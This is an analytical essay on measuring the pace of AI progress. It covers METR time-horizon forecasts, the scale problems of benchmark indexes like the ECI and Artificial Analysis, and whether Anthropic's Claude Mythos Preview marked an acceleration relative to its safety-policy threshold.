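On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, made a prediction that shows how extending a doubling time can go wrong. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured time horizon, at about five hours. Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

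The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. Cotra raised the median to 24 because recent growth might have been faster. The choice of trend mattered more than anything else in the forecast. From five hours in mid-January, the three doubling times for METR's new suite lead to very different results by the end of December:

- 17 hours with the trend since 2019
- 32 hours with the trend since 2023
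- 78 hours with the trend since 2024

Cotra's median was between the first two, and the 80th percentile was far below the third.

Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimate of 12 hours, half of Cotra's median forecast for December. In early March Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative, and guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours. The Opus 4.6 score alone was weak evidence for changing the forecast, because it was noisy and the trend since 2023 predicted about seven and a half hours for a model released then, well inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6. The old forecast looked worse after Mythos Preview. Starting from 16 hours in April, even the slow trend since 2019 reaches about 41 hours by the end of December, just above Cotra's 80th percentile.

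Nobody can score the forecast exactly, because the suite Cotra had in mind does not distinguish a model with a 24-hour time horizon from one with a 100-hour time horizon. Cotra expected this problem and doubted that METR could create enough similar tasks to measure models through the end of 2026.

Forecasts can also be too high. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back at arguments for very fast progress that had seemed reasonably compelling. Those arguments might have implied a time horizon of 8 hours by then, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours on the task suite in use at the time. Less than seven months later, Cotra reported a forecast that had been too low. Neither case shows that exponential trends are useless, but a doubling time estimated from a few years of data needs a wider range than Cotra's.

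Cotra also questions whether very long time horizons mean much. A one-hour debugging task is usually a job for one person, because each step depends on the last, but a team can split a month-long project into parts, and almost every project that takes years of work consists of shorter ones. METR already does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task. If most month-long projects are bundles of week-long tasks, a model that can reliably do a week's work might be able to do a month's work by keeping good records. Its time horizon would rise sharply after a modest improvement in ability. Cotra thinks splitting projects this way probably won't fully work, because people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it.

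### Longer tasks and messier ones

METR has responded to the ceiling by changing what it tests. In September 2026, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 before release on five tasks chosen for their relevance to AI research (METR, 2026). One was a restricted version of a public AI research and development contest, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

The November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Models did worse where the work called for judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. In the title of their report on the update, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

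Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but METR has to estimate more of their lengths because paying several professionals to spend a month on the same task is expensive. An error that changes every task's length by the same factor doesn't affect the growth rate. If METR's times were all twice as long as they should be, every time horizon would also be twice as long as it should be, and the doubling time would stay the same. But if METR overestimates long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, growth will look too fast.

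In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and that its tasks leave out work that needs judgement because a program has to be able to score them all. METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. That difference is a strong reason not to read a 12-hour time horizon as the ability to do 12 hours of anyone's job, but it affects the growth rate only if models are improving at a different pace on messy work.

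OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses data from the company's own research to estimate that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are much lower than METR's suite would suggest for the best models.

A rough calculation with METR's formula, treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, gives a 50% time horizon of a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, similar to METR's trend since 2023 but from a far lower level. The 80% time horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17, because the fitted curve becomes shallower. The 80% estimates are unreliable because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than any in OpenAI's two groups.

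The slow growth at 80% is consistent with Naam's argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. On METR's suite, the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar. If they are diverging on real research work, the length of tasks that models can sometimes complete is growing much faster than the length they can complete reliably.

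## Whether test scores can support a growth rate

The same results on OpenAI's research tasks gave a fast growth rate at 50% success and a slow one at 80%. Neither rate is wrong, but they use different ways of turning successes and failures into a number. Every benchmark involves a choice of this kind, and some critics doubt that test scores can support a growth rate at all.

### A scale without equal steps

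Temperature in Celsius is an interval scale, so one degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on it. Claims such as "this release was a big leap" or "progress has doubled in speed" need an interval scale because they compare the sizes of gains made at different levels. A scale that only ranks models can't support these claims, because you can know that B beats A and C beats B without knowing which step was larger.

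*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay, argues that most benchmarks do little more than rank models. The typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, scored by the fraction that a model completes, and its designers decide how many tasks to include at each level of difficulty. An improvement adds more points where they included more tasks, so a large improvement can raise the score less than a small one. On FrontierMath, which has 300 problems, a model that gains 20 percentage points has solved 60 more. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one skill that those 60 problems share.

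The ECI has the same problem, because the spacing between models comes from the S-shaped curve that links test scores to capability. On a test with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Ho and colleagues chose the curve for simplicity. A different curve might fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

The choice of axis can determine whether progress looks steady or explosive. The record ECI score has risen in roughly a straight line since late 2024, while time horizons in hours have curved upwards. If hours measured capability directly, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (4.8 hours) to Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Hardly anyone believes that about two models released less than three months apart. Plotting the logarithm of the hours gives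 a more sensible picture, but the logarithm is also a choice of scale.

### What a percentage hides

Suppose one release raises the best score on a test from 50% to 75%, and a later one raises it from 90% to 95%. The table compares the two gains in five ways.

| Measure | 50% to 75% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | +25 | +5 |
| Error rate | halves | halves |
| Odds of success | 1 to 3 (×3) | 9 to 19 (×2.1) |
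| Capability units, with a slope of 1 | +1.10 | +0.75 |
| Steps completed before the first failure | +2 | +10 |

The odds are the number of successes per failure. The capability units are the natural logarithm of the odds, which is how gains would be measured on the ECI's curve. The last row is for a long job made of independent steps, each with the success rate in the heading. A model that gets 90% of steps right completes nine on average before it fails, and one that gets 95% right completes 19.

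The first gain is five times as large as the second in percentage points, but only a fifth as large in completed steps. Someone who checks every answer by hand should probably care about percentage points, since the first release saves 25 corrections per hundred answers and the second saves five. Completed steps should matter more to someone who leaves an AI agent to work alone.

Real benchmarks give similar contrasts. In figures collected by Globaia, whose website charts AI trends, the best score rose from under 2% to 52% on FrontierMath and from 31% to 83% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Both gains are about 50 points, but the odds of success rose more than 50-fold on FrontierMath and only 11-fold on SWE-bench Verified.

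Saturation makes the gains from late releases look small for the same reason. In the next table, seven releases each add one unit of capability. The easy test has a difficulty of 1 and the hard test a difficulty of 5, both with a slope of 1.

| Release | Capability | Easy test | Gain | Hard test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 27% | – | 1% | – |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 23 | 2% | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 73% | 23 | 5% | 3 |
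| 4 | 3 | 88% | 15 | 12% | 7 |
| 5 | 4 | 95% | 7 | 27% | 15 |
| 6 | 5 | 98% | 3 | 50% | 23 |
| 7 | 6 | 99% | 1 | 73% | 23 |

On the easy test alone, progress would appear to have nearly stopped by the seventh release. Switching to the hard test after the fifth release would raise the measured gain per release from 7 points to 23, which would look like a breakthrough. On the hard test alone, progress would appear to stall for a long time and then suddenly take off.

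Test scores now rise through this whole range quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, models' scores on the original SWE-bench rose from low single digits to saturation in two years. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published research, they rose from about 20% to saturation in fifteen months.

Measures with such short lives provide little data for long-run trends. In its Gradient Updates newsletter, Epoch AI compares estimates of how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The error bars run from a 1.1-fold to a 300-fold reduction per year, partly because few capability measures last long enough to be useful.

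### What survives the objection

The best evidence that test scores measure something real is that they predict results the analyst hasn't yet seen. ADeLe rates the difficulty of test questions on 18 cognitive dimensions. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* reports that these ratings predict which questions a model will get right at least as well as other methods do, and much better outside the data used for fitting. ADeLe's scales measure the difficulty of questions, not the share answered correctly, so they don't saturate. Unlike an ECI score, a model's ADeLe score also stays the same when other models are added to the comparison.

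Good predictions of test scores can't show that the steps on the ECI are equal, because an analyst could stretch the top half of the scale and bend the S-shaped curve to match without changing any predicted score.

But many forecasts don't need equal steps. Epoch AI publishes a chart that converts any ECI value into an expected score on each benchmark, so a trend of 14 points a year gives a dated forecast for a particular test, which anyone can check later. Measuring time lags doesn't require equal steps either. If one developer matches another's best model nine months later, the lag is nine months on any scale that ranks the models correctly.

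Claims about acceleration depend more on the scale being even, because they compare gains from different parts of it. The ECI's trend rose from 6 to 14 points a year. If capability did not accelerate at all, a point near the top of the scale would have to represent less than half as much capability as a point lower down. That would be a large distortion, but it is conceivable, because many of the newer tests that separate recent models involve mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest.

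Agreement between measures gives a growth rate some support. Epoch AI found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up too, in October 2024, but by only 40%, compared with 90% for the ECI. Since the ECI roughly tracks the logarithm of the time horizon, the two percentages should be about equal if both measures captured the same thing.

The two measures are also not independent, because the ECI's inputs include METR's time horizons. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* suggests that twenty benchmarks with the same trend might provide about as much evidence as three independent data points.

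The essay is less critical of measures in natural units, which mean something outside the test. Its examples include METR's time horizons, the profits an AI agent earns, and studies of how much faster people work with AI help. Each additional dollar of profit, for instance, is the same size as the last.

### A test measured in running time

One of Anthropic's tests provides an unusually clear example of a natural unit. Anthropic gives each Claude model it releases code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. The rewritten code must pass the same correctness checks as the original.

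A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. The speedup grew by a factor of about 17 in eleven months, or roughly 22 per year. Rounding in the 3 alone means the yearly factor could be anywhere from about 19 to 27.

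Comparing two models this way largely avoids the problem of an arbitrary starting point. Mythos Preview's code ran about 17 times faster than Opus 4's, however slow the starting code was. The starting code still matters, because it limits how much improvement is possible. If it were already close to the fastest version the hardware allowed, both models would have scored only slightly above 1. Anthropic warns against reading too much into the absolute multiples, and says they don't mean that real training runs have sped up by the same factor.

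The rate of 22 times a year is also not the growth rate of capability in general. The task has a fixed goal and a timer that gives immediate feedback, so it suits a model that can try many changes quickly. Anthropic's results on research judgement rose much less. In selected cases where a researcher had taken a detour, the best model's suggested next step beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

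The unit is also natural for measuring code but not the programmer's skill. Improvements to code often multiply, so two separate changes that each double the speed make it four times faster. Opus 4 achieved 1.6 doublings, the human researcher 2 and Mythos Preview 5.7. On the same test, Mythos Preview therefore did 3.6 times as well as Opus 4 if we count doublings, and 17 times as well if we compare the speedups directly.

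Speeding up one part of a job also does little for the rest of it, a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law. If code of this kind took up a tenth of a project's time, making it 3 times as fast would make the whole project 1.07 times as fast. Making the code 52 times as fast would make the project only 1.11 times as fast.

### What else can raise a score

Even on a perfect scale, a higher score doesn't always mean a better model. The clearest other explanation is that the model used more computation per task. Developers now sell the same model at several effort settings, which control how much reasoning it does before answering. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 23 points higher on version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index at its highest setting than at its lowest. The cost per task rose from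 $0.98 to $10.04.

Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points at its highest setting, but it would have scored about 35 at its lowest, just below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. If every doubling of spending per task added the same number of points, each would add about 7 without any change to the model. The real gain near the top is probably smaller, since extra thinking usually helps less and less.

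Both the ECI and Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* use each model's best result across settings, so if developers keep adding more expensive settings, the trend will reflect higher spending per task as well as better models. Measuring the trend at a fixed cost per task would separate the two.

The software that gives a model its tools, limits its time and grades its work can also affect the result. METR's switch to new testing software alone shortened the measured doubling time between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 by about 10%.

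Artificial Analysis has changed similar details, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In June 2026 it replaced a terminal test that stopped agents after 100 rounds of work with one that allows 250. In September it raised the time limit for running programs in a science-coding test from 60 to 300 seconds, so that slow but correct code would no longer count as a failure. A longer limit can help a model that works slowly and carefully, although Artificial Analysis found that its limits mostly cut off models stuck in a loop.

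Developers can also train a model on work that closely resembles a benchmark. The resulting skill may be real but narrow, in which case the score overstates what the model can do elsewhere. Contamination is a cruder problem, in which test questions or answers end up in the training data and the model can remember them. The Gradient Updates article argues that tuning to benchmarks makes growth estimates too high, but it recommends only slightly more scepticism because models carry some of their skill over to other work.

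Private questions are the usual defence against both problems. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.2 of its index in September, it doubled the weight of tests with hidden questions or answers to 40%. Version 5 raised the share to 60% in October. The top model's lead over the strongest open-weight model (one published for others to run) then grew from 3 points to 12. IT之家 attributes the change to the private questions, which it says removed scores gained by optimising for public ones.

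That may well be part of it, and Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune more aggressively to benchmarks. But version 5 also gave more weight to long agent tasks and added harder tests, which widen gaps on their own. In the table of seven releases, the fifth and sixth are 3 points apart on the easy test and 23 on the hard one, with no contamination. A cleaner check would compare each model's scores on public questions with its scores on new private ones of equal difficulty.

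A gap between public and private scores is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove contamination. Opus 4.6's time horizon was much shorter when METR left out the public tasks, but METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

Finally, developers choose which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs a new model on twenty tests, and the results typically land 10 points above or below what the model's general ability would predict. Publishing only the better half raises the average by about 8 points. This doesn't change the measured growth rate if the developer does it for every release, but if it publishes everything one year and only the better half the next, the 8 points look like progress. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may cherry-pick, and reduces the effect by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which also report unflattering results.

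### When old scores change

A growth rate can also change later, because the organisations that publish indexes revise them. Epoch AI calculates all ECI scores together, so adding a new model or test can change the score of an old model that nobody has retested. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in the data Epoch AI used to find a 90% acceleration, but 153.1 in the September 2026 scores.

A larger revision appeared in November, after Epoch AI had switched to its Bayesian method. GPT-4 had scored 126.2 in September, and Globaia's chart of Epoch AI's data now shows it at 122. The new score is within GPT-4's old 90% interval. But GPT-5 is fixed at 150 by definition, so the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 grew from 23.8 points to 28. Average growth between the two models rose from 9.9 to 11.7 points a year, although both had been public for over a year.

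Artificial Analysis instead revises its index by replacing the tests. It used nine versions between January and November 2026. By November, it had dropped, replaced or revised all ten tests in January's version. The top score was 73 just before the January update and 50 just after it, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Joining the scores from before and after the update would make the best AI appear to have become much worse.

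Rescoring every old model on the new tests would fix this, but it costs money, and developers withdraw old models. Globaia stopped using the index for its chart of progress from 2023 onward because version 5 rescored only the newest models. In Raschka's online gallery, 87 models had a page on Artificial Analysis's site, but only 15 of them had a version 5 score on 2 November (Raschka, 2026, *AA Intelligence Index*). Some of the totals on those pages are estimates that Artificial Analysis posts until it has done its own testing.

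Artificial Analysis now uses a separate Progress Index for trends, which it describes as a single scale that stays consistent over time, so that people can compare models released years apart. The index covers the main language models since November 2022 and uses a method similar to the ECI's. This solves the problem of changing tests, but the spacing between models again depends on an assumed curve.

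Revisions are most misleading when someone compares a new score with an old one. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in September's version of the ECI, and Globaia's November chart puts Claude Fable 5.2 at 174. That would be a gain of 11.5 points in about five months, or nearly 28 a year, twice the earlier trend. But if the revision stretched the scale above GPT-5 as much as it did below, 174 would be about 170 on the old scale, and the pace would be about 19 points a year. The stretch above GPT-5 could be larger or smaller, so a reliable figure requires scores for both models from the same version of the index.

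## One large jump: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's own trend. Anthropic offered the model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company published a slope ratio for the first time in the model's *System Card* (2026), a long report on its abilities and risks, and put the ratio between 1.86 and 4.3.

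Anthropic had a practical reason to measure this, because its safety policy sets a threshold at AI that compresses two years of AI progress into one, a slope ratio of 2. The published range includes values on both sides of 2, so whether the threshold had been met depended on how Anthropic had fitted the trend line and what had caused the bend.

### How Anthropic drew the line

The AECI uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as the ECI. Anthropic fitted it to the scores of about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and tests link the internal scores to the public ones, so a score of 155 on the AECI may not match 155 on the ECI. This matters less for the slope ratio, which compares Anthropic's models only with each other.

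Anthropic took each of its models at the model's highest-scoring setting and kept only those that beat every earlier one, which left eight models up to Opus 4.6. It then fitted a line with one bend, much as Ho and colleagues had done, but tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn as the breakpoint.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the two ends of the range.

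| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 hardly changes the earlier slope but more than doubles the later one. Only two months and one new model follow Opus 4.6, so a break there counts the whole jump as two months of progress. A break at Opus 4.5 spreads the same jump over more than four months, which also include the ordinary step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

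A single jump can produce ratios like these even if the underlying pace never changes. Suppose scores rise by b points a year, one model lifts the whole line by J points, and the period after the breakpoint lasts t years. Then

slope ratio ≈ 1 + J / (b × t)

Anthropic later estimated that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above a line rising 13.6 points a year. The table uses those figures.

| Time from the breakpoint to the latest model | Slope ratio |
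|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4.5 months | 2.1 |
| 1 year | 1.4 |
| 3 years | 1.1 |

The first two rows are close to the ends of Anthropic's range. We would therefore expect a slope ratio of 2 or even 4 just after a large jump, whether the jump was a one-off gain or part of a lasting acceleration. We can only tell which it was by measuring later models.

### The date of a model that most people could not use

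The ratio also depends on the date assigned to Mythos Preview. Forecasting AI Futures uses Anthropic's chart to estimate scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. The next table shows the pace that eight-point gain implies for four possible dates.

| Date used for Mythos Preview | Days after Opus 4.6 | Points a year | Ratio to the earlier 15.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February, first internal use of an early version | 19 | 154 | 9.8 |
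| 7 April, announcement | 61 | 48 | 3.1 |
| 7 May, if a full release had taken another month | 91 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 9 June, general release of Claude Fable 5 | 124 | 24 | 1.5 |

The first row is unfair because it compares an internal date for one model with a public date for the other. The third row follows Todd, who described the jump as six months of progress in two months, or in three if a full release took a month longer. The last row uses the date when the public could first use a model of this class, so it measures the released curve. Measuring the internal curve would require internal dates for every model.

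None of the rows reproduces the published 67.4 points a year, which would need a gain of about 11 points in 61 days. Forecasting AI Futures noticed the mismatch and suggested that it may have misread the chart. The scores are also too uncertain for a two-month slope to mean much. Anthropic's later interval for Mythos Preview was 156.2 to 162.8, and that uncertainty alone could lower the slope by 16 points a year or raise it by 24.

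### Too few hard tests

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to see whether the ratio changed. It also refitted the whole index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it is released. It gave no figures for either check. It called the ratio relatively stable when it removed data, but it also wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly with the dataset and method. The existence of a bend is therefore better established than its size.

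Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were below Mythos Preview's level, so they mainly showed that the model was better than they could measure. The few harder benchmarks had a large influence on its score.

The error bars probably understate this problem. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a plain average, leaving out a random fifth of the items moves the result only about half as much as drawing a new set of items would. The AECI's true uncertainty could therefore be about twice what the bars show, though the AECI isn't a plain average. Resampling also can't reveal a bias that most of the benchmarks share.

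Anthropic named benchmark selection as its greatest uncertainty. It used the tests it tracks regularly and acknowledged that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Todd's best guess is that the AECI contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the public ECI near the top. Mythos Preview was especially strong at agent tasks, so it may have gained more on Anthropic's index than it would have on Epoch AI's.

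Forecasting AI Futures adds that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks. This would inflate the company's scores, but it would create a bend only if the optimisation had increased with Mythos Preview.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic's threshold applies only to an acceleration that AI research tools likely caused. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking the tools did not cause this one.

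The most direct evidence came from interviews with the people responsible for the gains that Anthropic could identify. They told the company they had made them without significant help from the AI models available at the time. If that is right, it nearly settles the question, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic withheld the details as commercially sensitive, though it gave some of them to external reviewers.

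Anthropic also argued that any AI help in developing Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend doesn't show how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research. This is a good reason not to use the ratio to judge the new model. But it doesn't settle whether the earlier models caused the bend, which also matters to a company that wants to know whether AI is speeding up its research.

A third argument was about productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so a fourfold gain in people's output does not make models improve four times as fast. Anthropic estimated that overall progress sped up by a factor of less than 2, and that reaching 2 would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

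Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagrees about the size of that effect. According to Forecasting AI Futures, Greenblatt estimates that a true fourfold gain would speed up progress about 1.75 times. To compare the two estimates, we can assume that

speedup in progress = (productivity gain)^e

Anthropic's figures, in which doubling the pace of progress takes a productivity gain of about 40 times, imply that e is 0.19. Greenblatt's imply 0.40. With Anthropic's value, a fourfold productivity gain makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, while with Greenblatt's, a gain of five to six times doubles the pace. The two values therefore give very different estimates of how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

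They differ less on what caused the bend, because what matters is the productivity gain before Mythos Preview. Todd reports that in February Anthropic's researchers thought Opus 4.6 had made them about 2 times as productive at the median and 2.5 times on average. Even with Greenblatt's higher value of e, those gains would make progress only 1.3 to 1.45 times as fast, well short of the lowest published slope ratio. The researchers may also have overestimated the gains. The survey about Mythos Preview was an informal, optional poll on Slack, and Greenblatt put the true gain from that model at about 1.6, not 4. This argument doesn't depend on the confidential interviews, and it makes AI assistance an unlikely explanation for most of the jump.

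Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. It found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These findings are evidence about what Mythos Preview could contribute to later models. Anthropic noted that checking only the positive claims introduced some selection bias.

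### Size, catching up or luck

A larger model, rather than AI, might have caused the bend. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as Anthropic's earlier models, which suggests it was about five times larger. Forecasting AI Futures cites leaked information that it belonged to a new tier above Opus. Moving up a tier gives a developer one large gain, and to repeat it the developer needs the money and chips for another increase of the same size.

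The evidence on computing power is thin, though. Forecasting AI Futures found no reliable figures for recent Anthropic models, and it notes that 10^27 operations, a figure mentioned in speculation about the training run, would be roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest models. Greenblatt suggested that Anthropic had either scaled up or improved pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training. Anthropic's account of specific human research advances fits improved pretraining better. Either cause could produce a one-off jump, but a developer could make another research advance without buying five times as many chips.

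Todd also suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up. Its best public model in February, Opus 4.6, scored about 155 on the public ECI, two points below the industry's trend line for reasoning models. A developer that is behind can improve faster than the frontier for a while, partly because others have already shown what works.

Ramez Naam supported this interpretation with a chart that converted Anthropic's scores to the public scale and put Mythos Preview at about 161, roughly on the industry trend. The conversion, which Naam did with Claude, was rough, and Forecasting AI Futures found that its score for Claude 3 Opus did not match the public one. Todd had heard that 161 was slightly too high because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A lower score would put the model even closer to the trend.

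Naam's chart used the same data as Anthropic's, as a reader pointed out under Todd's post, so it is not a second measurement. It also can't refute the bend, because Mythos Preview could be an ordinary step for the industry and a very large one for Anthropic. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* argues that comparing Claude models with each other is the right approach, and it is right for judging whether Anthropic has sped up. The industry comparison is more useful for forecasting the frontier, because a developer that is only catching up should slow down once it has caught up.

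Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke, catching up, or an unusually large increase in training compute, but did not rule out two others that would imply the fast pace would last. AI might be learning general skills, such as planning and correcting its own errors, that help it with tasks of any length, or it might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster.

### From one jump to five-year tasks

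Forecasting AI Futures also projected time horizons if the fast pace continued. It treated the 4.28 ratio as 8.6 months of progress in two months. Time horizons had been doubling about every three months, so 8.6 months of progress equaled 2.86 doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's time horizon from 12 hours to 87. It then assumed a speedup of about 3, near the middle of Anthropic's range, which would shorten the doubling time to one month. Seven more doublings by the end of 2026 would give a time horizon of about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

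These results are very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. The essay read an eight-point gain off the chart, which corresponds to about six months of earlier progress rather than 8.6. Six months is two doublings, which gives 48 hours instead of 87. If an AECI point were equivalent to a public ECI point, at five points per doubling, the result would be 36 hours. Todd estimated about 40 hours from the past relationship between AECI scores and time horizons. METR's measurement of 16 hours or more is compatible with all of these figures.

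The essay also counts about seven months between the announcement and the end of the year, but there were nearly nine. Using the correct number would raise the final figure from five years of work to almost 19 years.

The essay's author did not think monthly doublings were likely and called all the numbers extremely uncertain. The author cautioned that Mythos Preview might be an outlier, and that Anthropic could easily have announced it much earlier or later. The author nevertheless thought progress would probably stay faster than before, and gave roughly even odds that AI could automate all AI research before 2028. A forecaster can reasonably hold that view, but the two-month slope adds very little support for it.

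### What the next models showed

The first test came nine days later, when Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7. The company fitted a straight line to its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 and found that Opus 4.7 was 1.0 AECI points above the line, within the error bars. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. thezvi concluded that Mythos Preview jumped because it was larger, since a model in the older Opus tier had stayed on trend.

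That is probably part of the explanation, but the gap was only nine days, so any research speedup from Mythos Preview had barely had time to affect Opus 4.7. Anthropic might also have used the larger model to help train the smaller one, and without that help Opus 4.7 might have fallen below the trend.

Claude Mythos 5, the model underlying the public Claude Fable 5, provided a better test in June. Anthropic scored it at 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9, a gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks. That is about 14 points a year, almost exactly the old pace. Anthropic concluded that the trend line had moved up without becoming steeper, and that the result was inconsistent with gains that compound from one model to the next.

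The test was weaker than that conclusion suggests. If Anthropic's pace had doubled to 27 points a year, Mythos 5's expected score would have been about 163.6, which is inside its 95% interval of 157.3 to 165.4. At 67.4 points a year, the expected score would have been 170.5, far above the interval. Mythos 5's score was therefore good evidence against the highest slope in the April range but did not rule out the lowest.

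A test in which models speed up AI training code showed the same pattern of a large step followed by a small one. Anthropic repeated all the runs in June on one kind of processor, after finding that the earlier runs had used several. Opus 4.6 made the code 31 times faster, Mythos Preview made it 61 times faster, and Mythos 5 made it 70 times faster. But Opus 4.7 reached 51 times, so most of the gain on this task had also reached the Opus tier. Opus 4.8 fell back to 33 times, largely because it tended to stop after one further round of improvements.

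The public ECI covers the whole industry. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on 9 June, when Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models was at 162.0. Fable 5 is one of the 13 models used to fit that line, which makes the agreement less impressive, but a line fitted to the other 12 would have predicted 161.8, which is also close to its actual score. The jump had not visibly changed the pace of the public frontier.

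For Anthropic, the same scores support the catch-up explanation. Its best public score rose about 7.5 points between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. The industry trend accounts for 4.8 of those points, and the rest took Anthropic from two points below the trend line to half a point above it. Users may have felt the whole gain at once. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, calling Fable 5 the biggest step up since Opus 4.5.

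Withholding Mythos Preview also changed how the industry's progress looks. If Anthropic had released it in April, and if Naam's estimate of 161 is right, it would have beaten the existing record by about 2.5 points. GPT-5.5 Pro, released 16 days later, would then have raised the record by less than a point instead of 3.2. The record at the end of April would have been nearly the same, but most of the increase would have come from Anthropic instead of OpenAI.

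### How the slope ratio changed after April

Anthropic's later system cards mostly compared new models with the old trend line. Opus 4.7 and 4.8 scored below Mythos Preview, so they left the slope ratio unchanged. Mythos 5 set a record, so it entered the calculation, but Anthropic gave no new ratio in the text. The formula for a one-off jump suggests that, with a break at Opus 4.6, the ratio would have fallen to about 2.3 by June simply because more time had passed.

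In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1, making it the first Opus model to score above the old trend. If the Opus tier was still smaller than Mythos, this weakens the idea that size alone explained the jump, because a smaller model had now reached the same level. Anthropic still saw no further change in slope but called the picture "not conclusive".

Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation. Its score was the highest so far, but statistically indistinguishable from that of Mythos 5. By September, the company was calling Opus 5 its previous frontier model. Because so few models set records, including or excluding one can noticeably change the fitted slope.

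The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 rescored all the recent models. The table compares the scores in the three cards.

| Model | June card | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.9 | – | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 161.3 | 159.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 162.1 | 160.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | – | 162.0 |

On the September scale, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5, a rate of roughly 10 points a year. Comparing Mythos 5's June score with Mythos 5.1's September score gives a gain of only 0.7 points in about three months, which could make progress seem to have stalled. Anthropic considered the 2.5-point gain consistent with the trend from before Mythos Preview, and concluded that Mythos Preview's jump had been "a one-time event" that shifted the trend line upwards.

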